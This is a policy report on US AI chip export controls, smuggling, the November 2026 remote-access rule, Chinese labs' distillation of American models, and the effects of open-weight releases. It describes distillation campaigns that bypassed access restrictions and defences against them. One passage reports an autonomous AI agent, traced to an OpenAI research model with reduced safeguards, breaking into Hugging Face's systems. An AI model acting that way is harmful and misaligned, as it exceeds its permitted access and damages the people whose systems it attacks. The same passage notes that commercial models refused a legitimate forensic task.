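Chips also go out of date. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, new chips will do twice as much for the same money after about 21 months. A follower that cannot buy new ones therefore falls further behind, even if it keeps every chip it has.

### The rules since 2022

| Date | Measure |
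|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits, which now cover weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | It publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the next administration never enforces |
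| April 2025 | It requires licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, but China then restricts imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | A new rule allows case-by-case approval of H200 sales |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts chips that Chinese companies use remotely |

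Until 2025, US export controls limited the quality of China's chips more than the number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* describes the 2023 rules as reinforcing those of 2022. Chinese companies could buy the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections to other chips, until the new rules blocked its sale in October 2023. Nvidia responded by designing the H20. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips, most of them weakened versions, legally reached China in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B that year.

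The December 2024 rule, which Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises, targeted Huawei's supply of memory. The 2025 changes had more to do with trade. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume chip sales to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials.

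The H200 was the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out how officials would review the sales and limited a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to customers in the United States. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this could allow sales of a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make for itself that year. But Chinese companies had to wait several months to order any, and could then do so only for specific institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

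### Ways round the rules

The simplest way for a follower to get around chip controls is to buy chips before they start. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first rule took effect. But stockpiles age, and by 2026 the A100 was six years old.

Smugglers buy chips through companies in countries where the sale is legal and then ship them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents that Feith cited, estimates the size of this trade in two ways. The first method counts chips that went missing outside China and allows for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second uses the number of sellers inside China and how much each appears to sell, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggling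 would be China's main source of AI computing power.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the missing chips Epoch AI could count. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Epoch AI's total also depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central guess is three-quarters, but it allows for anything from 20% to 90%.

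Other evidence does suggest a large trade in restricted chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them abroad. Citing the Financial Times, 황 (2026) reports in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained models in South-East Asian data centres. Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

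China can also make its own chips, but Huawei's most powerful one, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with memory as the main bottleneck. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025. That share was falling, and it excludes smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points by Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI later estimated from customs records and Chinese production that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United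 States.

For AI development, the computing power Chinese companies can use matters more than the amount they own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a count of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services. A second analyst, who had not seen that figure, estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second analyst says the estimate involved a good deal of guessing and warns that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

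### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting foreign chips to Chinese companies was generally legal until November 2026. US officials had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the government control such access. Pressure grew in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

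Commerce then issued a rule that BIS itself said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Commerce issued it as an "interim final" rule, which let the department skip the usual public comment period before the rule took effect, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to the supply of chips rather than to contracts for renting computing power. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

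"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2. A Chinese company could still run experiments below the limit, but it would struggle to train a frontier model. It also cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among networked data centres, because the rule counts linked sites together.

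| Part of the rule | Start | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power | 19 November 2026 | Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products |
| Licences for data centres that already did so before the rule | Operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027 | Lawyers are still working out how the recommender exemption applies |
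| Licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | 19 November 2026 | Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the seller files reports |
| Fewer ways for foreign chip factories to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted one | 19 November 2026 | Chip designers with approved or authorised status |

The rule gives some shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. An earlier draft reportedly covered Norway and South Africa as well as the five countries.

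The exemption for American companies applies only to the licence for those five countries. An American cloud company could import chips into Malaysia without that licence, but it would still need a licence to give a Chinese customer more than the permitted amount. An operator must also get a licence if it starts serving such customers later. The rule does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States, since nobody exports them.

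Officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule could be close to a ban or little more than paperwork. The recommender exemption will be hard to police because chips used to recommend videos can also be used to train a language model.

Lenders reacted quickly to the US chip curbs. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving Chinese companies, were delayed or lacked lenders. Nobody had reported a cancellation.

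### Evidence that the controls slow China

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from 26 November in The Business Times, reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. An unnamed source said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The story also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

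The rule was only a week old, so it cannot explain much of the delay so far. The source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's 12-month forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not produce. Both companies also have a reason to blame Washington if their models are late.

If Moonshot is right, though, the effect would be considerable. Between releases, a company's best model falls one month further behind for each month the frontier advances. Its average lag is therefore the lag on release day plus half the interval between releases. Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would add three months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before. The national gap would grow by less if other Chinese developers released good models in between.

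Chinese developers complained of a shortage well before this rule. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Feith notes similar public statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, January 2026) described Chinese technology leaders as tempering expectations. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said meeting customers' demands used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Companies may make such complaints partly to win government support, but they are also telling investors and customers that they are weaker than their American rivals.

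SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. This suggests that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute.

Prices are more reliable evidence of a chip shortage than complaints are. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not pay that if they could get enough chips legally. A company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money. If effective computing power grows 52-fold a year, as Epoch AI's figures imply, halving it sets the company back log 2 / log 52 = 0.18 years, or about two months. The delay would be longer if the company could not find enough chips at any price, and shorter if it bought only some of them from smugglers.

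### Evidence that they do not

Through four years of controls, Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier, some with remarkably little computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably prompted many of China's efficiency gains. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

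Chip scarcity probably does push Chinese developers to be more efficient, but Hugging Face describes only a correlation, and developers everywhere have reasons to cut costs. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods. American developers can use the same savings on far more chips, so these shared efficiency gains do not close the gap.

China's chip industry provides the other evidence. Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million (41%) of the four million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, including about 812,000 from Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

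Market share is a poor measure of Huawei's progress because the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best products in China, so Huawei could gain share without improving its chips. Counting cards also ignores differences in speed. Even if all 812,000 cards had been as good as the Ascend 950, they would have matched only about 400,000 H100s. Huawei's output shows that China would keep some capacity under a complete ban, so the effect of a ban would be smaller than the drop in imports.

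It is harder for supporters of the controls to explain why Beijing restricted imports of the H20 chip if Chinese developers are desperate for chips. Beijing may think that a chip industry Washington cannot cut off is worth a few years of slower models. In that case the shortage is real, but Beijing is causing part of it, so American policy accounts for only part of the delay.

### The missing comparison

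Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls, so a measured gap that stays at seven months could mean either that the controls do nothing or that China would otherwise have been catching up. If effective computing power grows 52-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a tenfold American advantage. If free trade in chips had reduced that advantage to threefold, the gap would be log 3 / log 52 = 0.28 years, or a little over three months, and the controls would be adding almost four months.

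A model can provide an estimate of the missing figure, but much of the result depends on its assumptions. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips reached China by sale or smuggling. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would have 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The same conversion gives a lead of nine to 12 months in the first case and two weeks to just under six months in the second. A perfect ban might therefore extend the lead by several months compared with unrestricted sales. But some chips get past the actual controls, and a country's annual chip supply is a poor guide to how many chips its best developer uses for one model.

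Comparing the gap before and after each rule would not show whether chip controls slow China either. US officials tend to tighten controls when Chinese progress alarms them, so a rule may follow a period of unusually fast catching up. Its effects then take time to appear, because companies still have their old chips and models take months to train. Chinese developers may also respond to a chip shortage by distilling American models more, so chip controls could look useless until American companies blocked distillation as well.

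Better evidence would come from comparing Chinese developers with each other, much as Liu and colleagues compared firms after the 2007 export restrictions. The November rule allows such a comparison because it should hurt companies that rent most of their chips abroad far more than companies that have them at home, while distillation safeguards could affect both. If the companies that rent abroad fall behind the others in 2027 on tests with unpublished tasks, and both groups had relied on distillation to a similar extent, lost computing power would be the likely reason.

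That comparison needs figures for how much computing power each developer gets from owned, smuggled and rented chips, and how much it uses for research, training and serving customers. It also needs a record of which licences officials grant. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The new rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, so some of the figures may soon exist, but the government does not have to publish them.

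Moonshot's next release will be a weak test of whether chip controls slow the company. If it comes six months after Kimi K3, it will be released in January 2027, before the deadline for existing rental arrangements, and Moonshot could have done most of the training by then. Its models from the second half of 2027 will be a better test.

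## How much does training on a rival's outputs transfer?

A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough American chips can still pay for answers from an American model running on someone else's chips. It can then train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. US officials think distillation explains most of China's recent catching up. People familiar with Chinese developers' work disagree, and nobody has measured how much distillation contributes.

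### How distillation works

A developer chooses questions, often in an area where its own model is weak, and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. The developer saves the answers and, where it can, the reasoning that led to them. It discards bad examples, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text piece by piece, as models learn from books and web pages.

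Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives every possible next word. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so customers can train only on the text the models produce.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story from 17 November, describes a typical project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

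This kind of training takes very little compute. It needs about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 6 × 72 billion weights × 21.5 million tokens, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed performs that many in under seven hours, although a model this large needs several chips to hold it. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took over 400,000 times as many operations. But the researchers started with a model that Alibaba had already fully trained, and distillation did not replace that earlier training.

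Distillation mainly saves the work of finding good answers. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to produce one correct example, while a good teacher model may need only one. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

The benefit of training on another model's outputs varies a lot. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a DeepSeek test in which a model trained on R1's outputs averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks, against 58.45 for one trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a similar test by the French company Mistral, the gap was much smaller, at 60.71 to 58.91. Both companies used outputs from their own models, so they had the full reasoning, which an outsider may not get.

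### Distillation in China

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that companies were writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the material.

Some of this work is public. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, so that they could train a smaller model to write such plans. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not direct companies to distil American models.

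The review shows that distillation is common, but not how much it helped China's best models, because most of these projects trained small models for specific tasks, some with teacher models that were no longer at the frontier.

### What American companies reported

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. Anthropic published the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

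| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| Z.ai | None reported | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

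The September report also accuses SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning and its skill at coding and using software tools. Anthropic traced them through internet addresses, account details and the data attached to requests. The request data in Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

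Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' and kept at least some of them for training. Information also flowed the other way, because the forwarded requests gave Anthropic, an American company, login details for a Russian government database and surveillance data from a user it thinks was linked to the Chinese army.

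These counts are a poor measure of what the companies learned. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, stresses that the counts are allegations nobody has independently verified. The exchanges also had different purposes. Z.ai, for example, used most of its roughly three million exchanges from one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

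Lambert, writing after the February report, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. The open model Olmo 3 used a 20-billion-token dataset for one of those stages. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

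The September figures weaken that last judgement, because DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times as high. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and programming.

### The US government's accusation

The US government went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

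The agencies base that conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much capability they gained. Some details are also doubtful. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of these models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could have contributed to later versions of V3, but the agencies don't separate R1 from V3.

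DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out whatever it spent on collecting data from other models, so that figure understates what a company without such data would need to spend.

### The main reason, or one factor?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic took a position between the two in February, saying that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

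The timing gives the official's claim only limited support. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the Chinese frontier was 26 points behind in September 2023 and three behind in January 2025. Much of that period came before the campaigns the agencies describe. However, the agencies say DeepSeek trained R1, the model that brought the gap down to three points, partly on the outputs of American models. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about nine points, even though the distillation continued.

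The official's explanation could still be right. Chinese developers could have trained on GPT-4's answers in 2023 without anyone noticing, and faster American progress could have hidden the benefit of distillation in 2025. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot settle the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector, so they don't settle it either.

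China defends distillation as standard practice. According to a US official, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

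The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard practice, and American laboratories routinely use it on their own models. But the American complaint is about fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which are not standard practice anywhere. Whether a company obtained its data honestly doesn't affect how much the data helped.

### What a student does not learn

A model trained on a rival's outputs learns best the skills its developer asked the rival about. *ReAD* (2026) tested three distillation methods that each target one skill, such as mathematics or coding, and found that the gains were mainly in that skill. Anthropic reports a broader effect in its own experiments, where models that learned to reason from a frontier model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training examples contained little about either.

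Both results could be correct. Training on one type of equation may teach a model little else, while training on thousands of long, varied solutions may teach it generally useful habits, such as checking its work. Anthropic's finding also supports its case for stopping distillation, so an independent replication would be useful.

Recovering from mistakes is harder to copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation is known to degrade badly over long tasks. The student has learned from situations the teacher got into, so its own mistakes may put it in situations that none of its examples cover. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. On average, it will spend about 5% of a ten-step task off course, but about 37% of a hundred-step task. A student could therefore come close to its teacher on a test of short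 questions and still fail at long tasks.

Developers can reduce this problem by having the student model attempt tasks itself and reinforcing what works. The teacher model can grade the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way. But the student still has to generate the attempts. Lambert points out that this accounts for most of the computation in reinforcement learning and that another model's outputs cannot replace it. Chip controls therefore still affect a company with unlimited access to the outputs of American models.

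A student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus line, which he attributes largely to good distillation inside the company. If a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem on any one try, four independent tries will produce at least one correct answer to about 97% of the problems. A developer that can check the answers can keep the correct ones and train the student on better work than the teacher usually produces. This method works much less well where nobody can check the answers, and it helps little with problems that the teacher never solves.

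Outputs also leave out most of what a company needs to make the next advance, including the teacher's training methods, the results of failed experiments and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

A developer can also get some of that missing research by using a frontier model as an assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design and to build environments for reinforcement learning, and Z.ai used it to write training tasks and score data. This kind of help would still be useful even if American companies made their models' outputs worthless for training.

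### Does Kimi K3 show the limits?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of them. The British and American testers had switched off those safeguards in the US models, so they measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

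Anthropic's experiments count against the idea that blocked answers explain the poor hacking performance. If general reasoning carries over to hacking even when the examples contain little about it, blocked answers should not have left such a large weakness. Chinese models have also trailed at hacking since at least early 2025. Hacking tasks are long, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin an attack. Moonshot may have put less effort into them, or had too little computing power for the practice they require.

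Kimi K3's results in other subjects would help distinguish between these explanations. If blocked answers are the cause, the model should also be unusually weak in the areas of biology that Anthropic restricts, even on short questions, and should do better on equally long tasks that Claude answers freely. If the cause is a lack of practice with long tasks, the model should struggle with them in every subject.

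### Defences and what they cost

American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts, check customers' identities and show summaries instead of their models' full reasoning. In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its newer methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this refers to Claude's reasoning, not to all of its outputs.

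Hiding a model's reasoning reduces how much capability transfers to a student model trained on its outputs. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second student failed 44% more tasks than the first but could still program well.

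Experiments on smaller models give more mixed results. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences that alter what a model returns, using 10,000 questions and two Qwen models as teacher and student. The defences included rewording answers, inserting wrong ones, cutting them short and removing the reasoning. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only in mathematics, where the student's score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its score for writing short programs did not fall.

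This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a short program contains most of the reasoning needed to write it, whereas fixing a fault in large software takes a long search that the final answer doesn't show. Jiang's student was also already a capable model, so some defences may have looked useless because distillation had little to add. The results still cast doubt on one of the US agencies' recommendations, to alter answers subtly for suspected distillers. When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with wrong ones, the student got slightly worse at conversation but not at coding. Honest customers whom the company suspected by mistake would also get the bad answers.

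Measures against distillation already affect ordinary users. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says that on some models new accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. It acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. The restriction has forced some developers to change their software. 许 reports that the company's filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000 and that customers now pay for blocked requests. At that rate, a service with 100 million honest requests a day could still block tens of thousands of them. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business.

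Anthropic acknowledges that no defence is complete. Even blocking most exchanges may leave enough to be useful. Just 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, roughly 300 times the number of answers that the Shanghai researchers used. Distillers can also switch to whichever American company protects its models least, so one company's defences may not reduce distillation overall.

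Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that anything short of cutting off all users would stop distillation, because the resellers who supply distillers also serve students, programmers and hobbyists. He finds penalties for particular companies more promising but doubts that the US government will risk a trade dispute. In June, the government had held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that in September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

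### Measuring distillation's share

To measure how much distillation helps, researchers could take several copies of a model that had not trained on the teacher's outputs and give each the same budget for further training. One copy would learn only from its own attempts and from human-written data. The others would also get the teacher's answers, summaries of its reasoning, or the reasoning in full. The researchers would then test every copy on unpublished tasks, including long tasks and tasks on subjects that the teacher's examples did not cover.

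*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports on training a small student model, with three billion weights, on the reasoning of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the commercial models' reasoning. On harder mathematics, training on questions and answers alone raised its score from 1% to 11%, and training on the reasoning raised it only to 12–16%. The low starting score on GSM8K suggests that the student may not have known how to set out an answer, so part of the gain could come from learning the format. These results can't be used to predict how much distillation would help a model hundreds of times larger.

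A full-scale version of the experiment could express its result as months of progress. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so if the model trained without a teacher finished three and a half points behind the best distilled one, distillation would be worth three months. The researchers would need to run the comparison twice, once with equal spending and once with equal numbers of chips. A Chinese company may be able to buy American models' outputs but not to spend the same money on chips, which would make distillation worth more to it than to an American start-up.

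A model that had learned nothing from the teacher would be hard to find, because the web is now full of AI-written text. The result would also not show how much each Chinese company had distilled.

Anthropic's new defences offer a rougher test. If Claude's reasoning was important to Chinese progress, the companies that collected the most should now slow down more than the others, especially on long coding tasks. But either the defences or November's chip rule could explain a late release such as Z.ai's. Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing how much of their training data came from other companies' models, but those that used fake accounts to get it are unlikely to do so.

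## What published weights and research give to rivals

A rival can learn from a model with published weights without using fake accounts. It can download the model, run it as often as its chips allow and read all of its reasoning. Whether the rival can then build something better depends on what else the developer has published.

### An idea, a tool, a capability or a recipe

A paper gives a rival an idea and some evidence that it works. OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning at length improved a model's answers, but OpenAI did not explain the training. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a method of training a model by letting it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Any developer with a good model could then try it. Papers that list their training settings also save other developers much trial and error. EleutherAI based the settings of its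 largest model on those in the GPT-3 paper because it lacked the resources to search for its own.

Published code can give rivals the tools to train a model without giving them the model itself. Nvidia published Megatron, its software for spreading training over many chips, but not the weights of the language model it had trained with it. Such tools matter most to inexperienced groups. The lack of published code delayed EleutherAI, an inexperienced group, longer than it delayed Meta.

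Published weights give a rival a working capability without having to train a model. They also reveal the model's design, because nobody can run a model without knowing it. The model makes an ideal teacher for distillation, because whoever holds the weights can see everything it calculates. A rival can also train the model further, as Chinese laboratories did with Llama, but it cannot work out from the weights the training data, the order of the training or the experiments that failed.

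Of the things a developer can publish, training data comes closest to giving a rival the means to build the next model, and leading developers rarely publish it. EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Data stays useful longer than weights because a developer can reuse the same text with a better method and more chips.

### From the follower to the leader

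The most capable open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best of them when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it a month later. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) called open-weight models "a category led by Chinese companies". Capabilities therefore also pass from China, the follower, to the United States, the leader, though OpenAI and Anthropic gain less from these models than American organisations that have no frontier model of their own.

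In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey (2026) describes a case from July in which an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of the American company Hugging Face. The company's staff wanted a model to help them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial frontier models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI, another American company, later identified one of its own research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main source of the attack.

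This is only one case, and nobody measured how much GLM-5.2 contributed or how long it would have taken to get permission to use one of the commercial models.

American companies can also supply chips that Moonshot lacks. An analyst in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once they had the weights.

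### Who can use Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to paying users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, along with a technical report and some of its infrastructure. The model is easy to download but hard to run. Even at four bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so it takes 18 H100 chips just to hold them. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators.

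A government or a large company would hardly notice that expense, but a small hospital could not afford 64 chips. Even under the November chip rule, a Chinese company can rent almost 12 times as many H100s without its supplier needing a licence. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changes little for China's security, because most people could not run them on a threatening scale and the United States, which could, already has better ones.

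An attacker can rent the chips, which weakens the engineer's first point. At an assumed $3 an hour each, 64 chips would cost $192 an hour. Others can also train smaller models on a large model's outputs, as DeepSeek did for the six it published with R1.

### What Kimi K3 can do in an attack

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined the model's hacking ability before its weights came out. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model starts with information about each flaw and has to exploit it. Its score depends on how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, which amounts to taking over the target.

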